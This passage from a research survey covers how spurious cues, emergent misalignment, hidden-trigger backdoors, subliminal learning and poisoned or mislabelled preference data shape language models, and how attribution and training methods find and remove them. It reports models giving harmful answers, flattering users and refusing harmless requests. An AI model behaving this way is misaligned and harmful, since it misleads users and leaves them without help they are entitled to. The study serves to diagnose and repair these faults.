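The Waterbirds training set has 240 mismatched images that a developer can use, but hospital data may have none. For instance, if one hospital's scanner stamps a code on every X-ray and that hospital has more patients with a disease, the code will help predict the disease throughout the training set.

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for a component that responds to such text. They studied an image model that divides each picture into small patches and has 144 attention heads, which determine how much information to take from each patch. One head stood out because it put up to 35% of its attention on a single patch. They counted an X-ray as affected if this head gave the top left corner more than twice as much attention as the central lung area. By this measure, 123 of 200 X-rays were affected,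 though the model did not necessarily misdiagnose them.

To test whether the text was responsible, the researchers painted over the corner with texture copied from the surrounding image. The head's attention to the lungs rose by 52% on average in affected images and hardly changed in the others.

They then fine-tuned all 12 layers of the model on 200 X-rays. Of the 123 affected images, 121 were still affected, and the total rose from 123 to 125. The average ratio of corner to lung attention fell only from 35.6 to 29.2. Fine-tuning just the last two layers left 122 affected, but this result is not very informative because changing those layers can't alter a head in an earlier layer.

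Removing the head did not produce a clear improvement either. In a version of the model that another developer had fine-tuned for diagnosis, switching the head off changed the predicted diagnosis for 4.9% of affected images and 5.2% of the others. Switching off three heads changed 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the model stores information about the text in many places, so other heads make up for the missing ones. But the results would look the same if the diagnoses had never depended on the text. The researchers measured how painting over the text changed the head's attention. Measuring how it changes the diagnosis would test that dependence more directly. There is also less evidence that the other two heads respond to the text, since the researchers picked them for their narrow focus and ran the painting test only on the first.

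Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that fine-tuning failed because the training data never contradicted the cue. If the text helps to predict the disease in every batch, the loss doesn't penalize the model for using it. This explanation fits the arithmetic of counterexamples, but the study doesn't test it or measure how well the text predicted the diagnosis in the 200 images. At least two other explanations are possible. Fine-tuning on so few images at a low learning rate may have changed the middle layers very little, whatever the data contained. And if the diagnosis didn't depend on the head, the loss wouldn't have pushed the head to change even if the text had been misleading.

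The head also behaved this way before the model had trained on any X-rays, so the medical data can't have created the behavior. The researchers propose a follow-up experiment that compares fine-tuning on X-rays with consistent text to fine-tuning on X-rays without text. But X-rays without text don't contradict the cue either, so they might leave the head's existing response to text intact. Adding a third group of X-rays, with hospital text assigned at random, would test the explanation better.

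### Suppressing a cue without learning when to trust it

Consistency training contradicts the cue directly. It trains a model to give the same answer to a question with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". In October 2026, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions of the method on two small chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B:

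- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) fine-tunes the model on prompts with the hint, using its own answers to the prompts without the hint as targets.
- Activation consistency training (ACT) makes the model's internal activations on the two prompts more alike.
- Attention consistency training (AttCT) does the same for its attention patterns.
- Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the hinted answer about as often with the hint as without it.

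To measure suppression, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answers correctly without a hint and added a hint naming a wrong option. Harmful-cue following is the share of these questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer. Helpful-cue following is the share of questions the model gets wrong without a hint that it answers correctly when given a correct one. A good repair should reduce harmful-cue following and preserve most helpful-cue following. They call a repair selective if harmful-cue following falls by at least 5 percentage points and helpful-cue following falls by no more than half as much. They had planned to use this threshold only for some later variants, so applying it to the four main methods is exploratory.

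The table shows how many percentage points each rate fell, averaged over six wordings of the hint in four positions.

| Method | Gemma, harmful | Gemma, helpful | Llama, harmful | Llama, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 30.4 | 38.4 | 4.1 | 14.6 |
| ACT | 25.2 | 30.9 | 18.6 | 24.7 |
| AttCT | 21.2 | 28.0 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| RMCT | 37.7 | 41.6 | 38.0 | 47.3 |

None of the methods was selective, and correct hints lost more influence than wrong ones in every case. The two rates come from different questions, so Gupta and colleagues also tested both kinds of hint on the same questions, all of which the model got wrong without a hint. With ACT, the share of correct hints that Llama followed fell from 66% to 18%, and the share of wrong hints it followed fell from 57% to 15%.

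How well the repair worked also depended on where the hint appeared. All the training hints came before the question. When the test hint was there too, ACT removed about 92% of harmful-cue following on both models, but when it was at the end of the prompt, ACT removed less than 10%. Llama trained with BCT followed wrong hints at the end more often than the original model did. Putting the training hints in all four positions made BCT work on hints at the end too, but correct hints still lost their influence.

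The training objective explains much of this, because a model can satisfy it perfectly by ignoring every hint. Only 239 of the 1,213 training hints were correct, and even for those the target was the model's own answer without the hint, which for Gemma disagreed with the correct hint 144 times. Gupta and colleagues therefore tried a version of BCT that kept correct targets, corrected wrong ones when the hint was right, and dropped the remaining examples. On Gemma, harmful-cue following then fell by 22.9 points and helpful-cue following by 24.3, so the repair was weaker and still not selective.

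The models may also have lacked the ability to distinguish plausible answers from implausible ones, which they would need in order to accept correct hints and reject wrong ones on questions they can't answer. Even before training, Llama followed correct and wrong hints at fairly similar rates. Finding out that a model relies on hints doesn't give it this ability. A different training signal might help, though. Gupta and colleagues cite a reinforcement learning study in which half the hints were correct and the reward depended on the right answer, and those models still did well when the hint was right.

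The researchers also ran a control that most other experiments lack. They trained the models on the same targets and general instruction data as BCT, but without hints in the prompts. This achieved about two thirds of BCT's reduction in how often Gemma followed wrong hints of the trained type, but it made Llama follow hints more often. On Gemma, much of the apparent benefit of targeting the cue therefore came from training the model on its own answers.

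### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Researchers who know the cue can also change how the model processes it internally. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes the unwanted concept's directions from the model's activations. Fel and colleagues' penalty on the background direction has a similar aim.

Researchers have also applied a related method to emergent misalignment, where they know an internal direction instead of a cue in the input. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they identified a subspace (a small set of directions) that they linked to misaligned behaviour, and projected it out of the activations on every forward pass during harmful fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell to 0.0%, compared with 27.5% when they removed a random subspace of the same size. The random control matters because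 removing any set of directions might disrupt what the model learns.

A second control tested whether the intervention was simply damaging the model's general behaviour as an assistant. The subspace overlapped considerably with a direction for that behaviour, so the experimenters removed the shared part and repeated the run. Misalignment was still 0.0%, and the average alignment score was 92.4, compared with 34.0 for the model trained without the intervention. Adding the subspace to an untouched model made it broadly misaligned, further evidence that these directions affect misalignment. Projecting the subspace out of the weight gradients had no effect, so the repair depended on removing it from the activations.

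Finding such directions may require a bad training run first. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) chooses which sparse autoencoder features to block by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning that makes it misaligned. This is harder to do before a developer has seen the failure.

A random subspace is also a weak baseline. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several defences and got the best overall results by mixing in safety examples that an aligned model predicted much better than a misaligned one did. This method uses some information about the failure but doesn't require identifying a concept inside the model. Beating a random subspace shows that the chosen directions matter, but not whether adding these examples to the fine-tuning data would work better.

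### When the developer doesn't know the cue

The Waterbirds results assume that the developer has already found the right cue, and they don't measure the work of finding it. Even JTT, which identifies the hard training images automatically, needs someone to label backgrounds in the validation set. Liu and colleagues note that this labeling could be difficult in real applications, and they leave open how well such methods work when the groups are wrong.

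Worst-group accuracy has the same limitation. If a bird classifier also relied on a photographer's watermark, a test that groups images only by bird and background might not reveal that reliance. The score could improve while the model still used the watermark.

Reducing a model's reliance on one known cue can increase its reliance on another, and a developer who tests only the known cue will see only the improvement. Gupta and colleagues tested their models on five kinds of hint left out of the training data, including arguments for a particular option. BCT reduced the influence of the hint it trained on, but it raised the rate at which Llama followed these arguments to a wrong answer, from 51% to 74%.

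## Experiments where the harmful training data are known

Bad training examples can change a model's behaviour without tying the change to a particular cue in the input. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is a convenient test for data attribution. Researchers know which examples are bad because they added them. A few thousand examples are enough to produce the effect, so researchers can retrain the model many times, and another model can score its answers.

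Researchers can check a ranking of the training data by counting how many of the top-ranked examples are known to be harmful, or by deleting the top-ranked examples, retraining, and seeing whether the model behaves better. A developer who wants to repair a model needs retraining to improve its behavior, which doesn't always happen even when many of the top-ranked examples are harmful.

### Some bad advice does more harm than the rest

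Paulo and colleagues tested retraining with three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, about careers, cars and education. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples from each, with 12 models for each condition. The 44 test questions ranged from what the model would do as ruler of the world to how to put out a pan of burning oil. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 9, and answers scoring below 3 counted as misaligned. For comparison, the researchers also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that estimates how harmful a text is. The table shows the results for career advice.

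| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | about 45% |
| Without a random 20% | almost unchanged |
| Without the most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Without the least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Without the 20% WildGuard rated most harmful | no significant change |
| Without the 20% WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

The ranking had a larger effect when Paulo and colleagues used it to choose which data to keep. They sorted the advice into tenths by influence and trained a separate model on each. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. The tenths in between fell roughly in order, so the scores are informative throughout the dataset, not only at its extremes.

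Deleting a fifth of the data has so little effect because the dataset contains far more bad advice than it takes to misalign the model. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 295, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all 5,900, so deleting 95% of them at random would not have fixed the model.

The most influential examples tend to be absurd. One tells an architect who wants to move into data analysis to practise drawing more detailed blueprints. One of the least influential recommends a beginner's Excel class to an experienced business analyst who asked for a rigorous course in risk analysis. To find out what makes an example influential, the researchers had a language model rate the advice for qualities such as wrongness, overconfidence and subtlety. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment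 less than selecting by influence did. The length of an example and the model's loss on it were poor predictors of influence. A developer can therefore use the influence scores to choose which examples to delete, but can't learn enough about the fault from them to guide the writing of counterexamples.

WildGuard was at a disadvantage in these tests because all the advice was bad. Paulo and colleagues therefore also trained on an equal mix of good and bad advice. WildGuard scored a bad example higher than a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC, the influence approximation they used. All the examples in WildGuard's highest-scoring fifth were bad, as were 96% of those in EK-FAC's. Even so, deleting EK-FAC's top fifth reduced misalignment slightly more than deleting WildGuard's, because the bad advice in it contributed more to the misalignment.

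All 11 models in the study, from four families, became misaligned when trained on the same data, but the examples that mattered most differed between models. The rank correlation between example scores was 0.75 to 0.85 when the same model was trained with different seeds. Between different models, it was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually had a smaller effect than using OLMo's own, and scores weren't clearly more similar within a model family. Scoring the data with a smaller model to save money is therefore risky.

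### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

An ordinary influence function measures a training example's effect on particular answers, including parts of those answers that have nothing to do with the fault. For example, one misaligned model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech. Influence functions traced this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

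Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, measure the effect on a concept instead. They start with a direction $v$ in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil". If $a(x)$ is the activation at one layer for a test input $x$, the strength of the trait is $f_v(x) = \langle v, a(x)\rangle$. They use this number as the behaviour in the influence formula, so the estimated effect of giving training example $z$ more weight is proportional to

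$$-\nabla f_v(x)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z).$$

The test answer still matters, but only through the strength of the trait in it.

The full calculation is slow, so Kowal and colleagues compare it with two faster scores. Both leave out the Hessian and ignore how a weight change made for one input affects the activations for another. Projection difference is the trait's strength in the training response minus its strength in the model's own response to the same prompt. Vector filter uses only the strength in the training response. Suppose the trait has a strength of 5 in one training response and 4.5 in the model's own response, and that the corresponding strengths for a second example are 3 and 0. Vector filter ranks the first example higher, although the model already shows the trait almost as strongly and has little to learn from it. Projection difference ranks the second higher. Scoring 1,000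 examples took 57 seconds with vector filter, 142 with projection difference and about 1,170 with either gradient method, not counting the time to compute the Hessian.

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four datasets: biased political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmful and half was harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, deleted the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, retrained, and had a judge score the new model from 0 to 100 for "evil". Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The scores that need less compute also outperformed them on opinions and medical advice, where the training data resembled the test questions, but vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples in the maths data.

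The ranking of the methods changed for sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users. Projection difference was best on the opinions and medical data, perhaps because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic and the subtraction accounts for that. The insecure-code results also show that an average can hide a harmful subset. Training on the whole dataset gave an evil score of about 1, but training on only the most influential 10% to 20% gave about 10.

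To make the rankings easier to interpret, the researchers grouped the training examples by the sparse autoencoder features they activated. For the revenge answer, the top groups under Concept Influence concerned slavery, conspiracy theories, crime and criticism of society, and most of their influence came from the bad half of the data. Deleting the groups that Concept Influence ranked highest also reduced the evil trait more than deleting those that influence functions ranked highest. But deleting groups is imprecise, because the top fifth of the features covered 70% of the training examples. A group's label may also describe the subject of the bad examples rather than what is wrong with them.

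Concept Influence usually requires someone to name the trait in advance. Kowal and colleagues avoided this in a small experiment. They trained a tiny story-writing model to produce hostile text whenever a hidden trigger appeared, then looked for features that were new after fine-tuning. Ranking the training examples by these features identified the responsible ones well, with an average precision of about 0.95 when half the data were bad. The researchers did not retrain the model without those examples.

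They also filtered OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on all the English data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning it on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest produced the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The smaller amount of data may explain part of the lower evil score, since that score generally rose with the amount of training data.

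### Finding bad examples and predicting their effect

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, developed a faster way to find planted examples. The same team had earlier found that comparing activations worked better than comparing gradients. Their new method, representation gradient tracing, combines the two. For each example, it takes the activation at the end of the prompt and joins it to a gradient, which gives the change in the activation at the start of the response that would make that response more likely. It then ranks training examples by how closely their combined vectors match the bad answer's vector.

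Li and colleagues planted three kinds of data and tested the method on three chat models. Precision is the share of the top 100 examples that belonged to the planted set.

| Planted data | Share of training set | Precision of representation gradient tracing | Best precision of six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 250 of 5,000 | 98–100% | 43–56% |
| Responses tied to a hidden trigger | 250 of 5,000 | almost 100% | 5–10% |
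| False facts about silver or Canada | 100 of 1,000 | 88–98% | 34–53% |

The method can also score single words. When a model gave the symbol for silver as Na, the method highlighted "Na" in the training examples that had taught the error, so a developer could correct that word and keep the rest. But the main experiments test only retrieval, and the planted examples closely resemble the test cases; for instance, both contain the hidden trigger.

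*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, tests both retrieval and repair. In the safety task, the researchers mix 66 to 97 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations. A harder version adds about as many look-alikes, in which the model safely refuses a similar request. They also delete the 30 top-ranked examples from the easier version, retrain, and measure how often the model fully complies with unsafe requests. The table averages their results over three models and three sets of unsafe data. Detection scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.01.

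| Filter | Detection | Detection with look-alikes | Unsafe compliance after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 49.6% |
| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 | 48.9% |
| Activation similarity | 0.81 | 0.56 | 47.1% |
| LESS | 0.68 | 0.46 | 40.7% |
| Training without any unsafe examples | – | – | 40.1% |

LESS, which compares gradients, was the worst of the three at detection, but deleting the examples it chose led to the safest models. It did better than WildGuard in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On average, deleting 30 examples achieved almost as much as never adding the unsafe data. But the individual results are noisy. In one case the model became less safe after LESS filtering, and one of the three test sets seems to have only 10 prompts, each answered five times. The retraining comparison has no random-removal baseline and doesn't include the look-alikes.

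A test on facts showed the same gap between retrieval and influence. BM25, a standard keyword search, was far better than LESS at retrieving the training examples that stated a fact, but deleting the top 10 examples from LESS made the models forget more. Llama 3.1 8B answered 29% of questions correctly after deletion with LESS and 39% after deletion with BM25. So an example can state a fact without being the main reason that a model knows it.

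Jiao and colleagues also found that LESS was no better than random selection at choosing 10,000 new training examples to improve a model's general knowledge, maths or logic. Finding data to remove and finding data to add may therefore need different methods.

Developers usually start from something their model has said, but Jiao and colleagues normally traced unsafe responses taken from a held-out part of the same dataset as the planted examples. When they traced a model's own unsafe responses instead, the detection score of LESS on one dataset fell from 0.72 to 0.006. Paulo and colleagues used the model's own answers successfully, but they contrasted good answers with bad ones.

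### Blocking the unwanted part of the update

A developer may not need to find the bad examples at all. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues proposed a method in May 2026 that looks for the unwanted lesson in the weight changes that fine-tuning makes. GRASP, short for gradient projection of associated spurious patterns, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the usual way with LoRA, which learns a small update $\Delta W$ for each of many weight matrices.
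2. For each update, find the strongest single pattern in it, $uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are its first singular vectors.
3. Discard the updates and fine-tune again from the start, subtracting $\langle g, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top$ from each gradient $g$ so that training can't strengthen that pattern.

GRASP relies on the unwanted lesson being the same in every example while the task varies. Suppose each gradient has a strength of 3 in the direction of a malicious persona and a strength of 1 in one of 25 unrelated task directions, all equally common. Averaged over the dataset, the persona still has a strength of 3, but each task direction has only 1/25, or 0.04, so the persona is the strongest pattern. If every example instead taught the same narrow skill with a strength of 5, the skill would be the strongest pattern, and GRASP would block what the developer wanted to teach. Gilligan-Lee and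 colleagues prove that the method identifies the unwanted pattern more accurately as the task becomes more varied and the pattern more dominant. They recommend that a person inspect the pattern before it is removed.

They tested GRASP on a 32-billion-parameter coding model and, for the other two datasets, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the first two rows, the task itself is harmful, so a high task score means the model learned to write insecure code or give wrong medical advice, as intended.

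| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted behaviour, usual method | Unwanted behaviour, GRASP | Task score, usual method | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% misaligned | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% misaligned | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 |
| Right-leaning posts about finance | 47.3% right-leaning | 39.7% | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 |

The misalignment figures leave out incoherent answers. With those included, the insecure-code model was misaligned 59.1% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and still 0.0% of the time with GRASP.

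On insecure code, the best published version of concept ablation fine-tuning, which requires a person to identify the unwanted concept, left 0.5% of answers misaligned and had a lower task score of 84.8%. The researchers also blocked a direction they found by comparing labelled good and bad answers. Misalignment was 0.6% after one pass through the data but rose to 3.3% after two, perhaps because the model learned the persona along other directions. With GRASP, misalignment was still zero after three passes.

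The finance result is less impressive. The model gave right-leaning answers to political questions 33.6% of the time before fine-tuning, so GRASP removed just over half of the drift. Both methods made the model's financial advice worse than it was before fine-tuning, when it scored 1.69. None of the comparison methods blocks a random pattern of the same size, so the tests don't show how much of the benefit depends on choosing the right pattern.

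### When the cause is spread across the data

GRASP works best when every example carries the same unwanted lesson, but ranking examples helps least in that case. If they all contribute equally, no small group is worth deleting. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) similarly found that no small subset of examples was critical to the concepts inside a network, because the network could still learn them after examples were removed.

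Subliminal learning is a harder case because the cause is spread across the training data and readers can't see it in the examples. For example, a teacher model that prefers dogs generates lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists also starts to prefer dogs, although none of the lists mentions an animal. A content classifier has nothing to detect, but attribution might still work because it doesn't depend on the examples' meaning.

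*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with three animals each. EK-FAC worked well for Qwen2.5-3B with dogs. The most influential 30% of the lists produced the full preference, and the least influential lists pushed it below the untrained model's level. The separation was weaker for elephants. On OLMo 3 7B, a version of the model that Paulo and colleagues used for bad advice, ranking whole lists made almost no difference except for dogs.

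Scoring single tokens worked better than scoring whole lists. The researchers kept each list but stopped the model from learning from chosen tokens. For Qwen with dogs as the favourite animal, learning from only the top-scoring 10% of tokens had the same effect as learning from the whole dataset. The signal may lie in a few tokens scattered over many lists, in which case averaging the scores over each list would hide it. Selecting the tokens on which teachers with different favourite animals would disagree worked even better in most cases. But this requires other teachers for comparison, and a developer who doesn't know where a trait came from is unlikely to have them.

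Planted data can also mislead researchers about how thorough a filter has to be. When all the career advice was bad, 295 examples were enough to cause the full fault. From an equal mix of good and bad advice, Paulo and colleagues trained a model on the fifth that EK-FAC ranked least influential. About 4% of those examples were still bad, but the model did not become misaligned. The number of bad examples needed to cause misalignment therefore seems to depend on the rest of the data, so a threshold from one experiment may not apply to another dataset.

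Some real faults, such as Tülu 3's false denials about inventors, don't come from bad examples. A benchmark that scores methods on finding bad examples can't measure how well they would trace such faults.

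## Retraining after tracing faults in real post-training data

A developer tracing a fault in a real model can't check the results against a known answer, as researchers can when they plant the bad examples themselves. Confirming a suspected cause by retraining requires the full training data and a copy of the model from before the stage that introduced the fault, and few companies publish either. Ai2 publishes both for its Tülu and OLMo models, and three projects in 2026 used them to trace faults that nobody had planted. According to Ai2, one of these projects, on Ai2's Dolci preference data, needed the individual responses, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes as well as the finished model.

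### From a bad answer to a dataset in Tülu 3

Murray and colleagues built TURF to trace one bad answer back to the feature of the prompt that triggered it and the training examples from which the model learned to respond that way. Because any feature of a prompt could be the trigger, including its subject, tone, layout or a single word, TURF compares short descriptions of prompts and responses.

To prepare, a language model writes ten descriptions of every training prompt, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and ten of every response, such as "provides code examples". An embedding model turns each description into a vector, and descriptions with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. A clustering algorithm then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same feature. When the researchers embedded whole prompts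 instead, they found it hard to separate style from meaning.

Given a bad answer, TURF takes four steps:

1. One judge model describes the answer in ten phrases without knowing what was wrong with it. A second judge, which does know, picks the three phrases most responsible for the failure.
2. For each of these phrases, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data.
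3. It looks up the prompts that go with those responses and counts how often each group of prompt descriptions occurs among them.
4. A model describes the failing prompt in ten phrases, and TURF assigns each phrase to its nearest group. The phrase whose group has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

The first step uses two judges because a single judge tends to restate the rule that the model broke. Suppose a user asks for a code-free explanation of mergesort, a sorting algorithm, in ten words or fewer, and the model sends a long answer full of code. A judge that knows the rule may only report that the model didn't follow instructions, which could describe many unrelated failures. But a judge that sees only the answer will mention the code, which TURF can search for.

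TURF linked Tülu 3's needless code to formal language. The key phrase described the response as providing extensive code examples, and the group for "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" had 831 hits among the 1,000 matches. TURF doesn't adjust this count for how common a feature is in the whole dataset, so a feature shared by most prompts could score highly for any behaviour. The word "elucidate" occurs mainly in one coding dataset, which is independent evidence for the link, but the researchers did not retrain the model to confirm it.

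A low count can also be informative. Tülu 3 sometimes credits Ai2 with other companies' models, and TURF traced this to prompts that ask who created an AI model. The count was only 212 because 220 of about 940,000 training prompts concern the model's identity.

Some faults can be traced without a special tool. Tülu 3 refuses harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and a keyword search found several training examples that refuse to give technical details of that phone. In another case, the training data were plainly bad because they paired ordinary questions, such as how to get a child interested in reading, with short stories as example responses. The finished model also answers some simple questions with fiction, about 8% of the time on the examples that Murray and colleagues show.

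Murray and colleagues confirmed two causes by retraining, including that of a harmless verbal habit. Tülu 3 tends to end its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct", a pattern that occurs in more than 100,000 training examples. They trained models on different amounts of these data, with the phrase left in or cut out. Models that never saw the phrase in fine-tuning never used it, so it did not come from pretraining. In the other models, its frequency rose with the number of examples that contained it and fell with the number that didn't.

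The other retraining experiment concerned the false denials about inventors. These come from coconot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teaches the model to challenge mistaken users. About 250 of the prompts ask when someone invented something they did not invent, and the responses correct the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to reject true attributions phrased the same way. The researchers trained a grid of models, varying the number of these corrections and the number of added examples that answer questions about true inventions. Removing corrections and adding true examples each made the models deny true facts less often.

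The models kept rejecting false attributions even when they had trained on fewer of these denials, so the 250 examples may have contributed little to the skill they were meant to teach. In that case, deleting them does little harm. If the skill had depended on them, adding true attributions would have been the safer repair.

The 250 examples were only part of the cause. When Murray and colleagues also left out the rest of coconot, the background rate of denials fell. The invention questions seem to have taught the model which form of question to reject, while the wider dataset seems to have made it more likely to contradict people in general. A developer who deleted only the examples that resembled the failure would leave the wider dataset's effect in place.

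The model also denied fewer true facts when the researchers put earlier exchanges before the question, even unrelated ones. Even with ten earlier examples of the assistant rejecting a claim, the rate of false denials was lower than with no context. A repair tested only in long conversations could therefore look more successful than it is. The retraining runs also left out the full reinforcement learning stage, which can strengthen or weaken such behavior, so the size of the improvement in a finished model is uncertain.

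### Matching preference pairs to a change in OLMo 2

Frank Xiao, a mentee in the SPAR research programme, and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire studied a more serious fault. During preference training, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction. Ai2 had released versions of the model from just before and just after this stage, so the researchers could compare their answers to the same prompt.

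Their method represents the change in behaviour as a direction in the model's activations, then looks for training pairs that point the same way. Let $h(x,y)$ be the earlier model's average activation when it reads response $y$ to prompt $x$. For $n$ prompts on which the two models differ, the direction of the change is

$$b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[h(x_j, y_j^{\text{after}}) - h(x_j, y_j^{\text{before}})\right].$$

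Each training pair has an accepted response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, which give a direction of their own:

$$d_i = h(x_i, y_i^+) - h(x_i, y_i^-).$$

A pair's score is the cosine of the angle between $b$ and $d_i$. Suppose the activations have only two dimensions, one for compliance and one for length, and $b = (1,0)$. If the accepted response is more compliant than the rejected one but equally long, the pair's direction might be $(2,0)$, which scores 1. If the accepted response is also longer, the direction might be $(2,2)$, which scores 0.71. A pair that favours refusal might have the direction $(-2,0)$, which scores −1.

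To find suitable prompts, the researchers had a language model write 8,000 harmful requests. They sampled 100 answers per request from each model, with and without formatting instructions, and had another model score the answers for toxicity. They kept the 150 requests that drew harmful answers only from the later model and only with a formatting instruction, and used the average over these prompts as the probe.

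They checked the probe by adding it to the earlier model's activations. The model then complied with many more of the harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but its answers to the same requests without the instruction hardly changed. The probe therefore seems to capture this particular fault, not just a general willingness to comply.

The researchers then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs, edited the dataset and repeated the preference training. To test each new model, they sampled 100 answers to each of 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions, taken from a collection of real chatbot conversations.

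| Change to the preference data | Fall in unwanted compliance | Effect on maths score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | None noticeable |
| Swap the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% | Small drop |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change |

The study's appendix reports that removing pairs and swapping pairs both made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, but its main text reports no such increase for removal.

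The highest-ranked pairs accept a harmful answer and reject a refusal, which is better evidence of mislabelling than the success of swapping. Goodfire takes that success as a sign that the pairs were mislabelled, but swapping would probably beat removal even if the labels were right, because a swapped pair pushes the model towards refusal while a removed pair has no effect. The way Ai2 built the dataset might explain such errors. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded their answers against a rubric. The top answer became the accepted response, and a random one of the others became the rejected response. If GPT-4o gave high scores for following detailed instructions, it could have rated a harmful answer above a refusal.

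The 84% figure needs more caution. The researchers chose the four source models by calculating what share of each model's accepted responses appeared in the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They did this with four rankings, and each gave a different set of models. The best result came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with all 150 prompts separately and keeps the closest match. Dropping four models also removes a lot of data. If all 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of pairs would include a response from at least one of the four, compared with the 8% of pairs removed in the first row of the table. Dropping four models chosen at random would be a useful comparison.

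The study compared the probe's ranking with random removal and two other rankings. For one, GPT-5-mini scored both responses in each pair for toxicity, and the researchers ranked the pairs by the difference. The other used LESS, the gradient method, adapted to preference training. With 30,000 pairs removed, the probe reduced the behaviour most. At the smallest deletion, the toxicity judge and the gradient method both reduced it more than the probe did, so a developer who wanted to keep as much data as possible might choose one of those. The 63% reduction is relative to training on the unmodified dataset, not to random removal.

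Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing time with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the toxicity judge. Building the probe costs extra. Sampling 100 answers to 8,000 requests from two models, with and without formatting instructions, produces 3.2 million answers to score. At the judge's price of $500 for about 756,000 responses, scoring them would cost about $2,100, or less if the answers are shorter. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts as the probe, but the toxicity judge needed none of this preparation. The probe costs less if a developer already has examples of the failure.

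Kowal and colleagues show that simple probe-based scores are first-order approximations of their own influence method, which gives a theoretical reason why a score that takes so little compute can compete with gradient-based methods.

The ranking can only be used once someone has noticed the fault. Goodfire also tried to find faults without choosing a behaviour first. It compared random user prompts with random training pairs and grouped those with similar directions. Two of the groups contained harmful requests that only the later model answered. The training pairs in one group favoured compliance, but those in the other favoured refusal, the opposite of what the model had learned. The grouping showed that harmful compliance had increased in general, but the researchers don't claim that it would have led them to the formatting trigger.

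### Predicting what Dolci will teach

Goodfire's probe for OLMo 2 required a model that already had the fault. Bhalla and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tried to predict faults from the preference data alone. They studied Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 used to train Olmo 3. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's companion set of supervised examples and trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting model's activations. They then sorted the autoencoder's features into 814 groups, each containing features that tend to be active together, such as those related to refusing or to religion.

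For each preference pair and each group of features $R$, they calculate how much more often the features appear in the accepted response than in the rejected one:

$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{g \in R}\left(\mathbf{1}[g \text{ in accepted}] - \mathbf{1}[g \text{ in rejected}]\right).$$

Each bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the feature is present, meaning active on more than 1% of the response's tokens, and 0 otherwise. Suppose ten features represent refusal. If seven are present in the rejected response and one in the accepted response, $u$ is −0.6. The researchers also sort the pairs into 512 topics and compare the average of $u$ within a topic with its average over the other pairs. If $u$ averages −0.4 for dangerous requests and 0 for everything else, they would predict that preference training will make the model refuse fewer dangerous requests.

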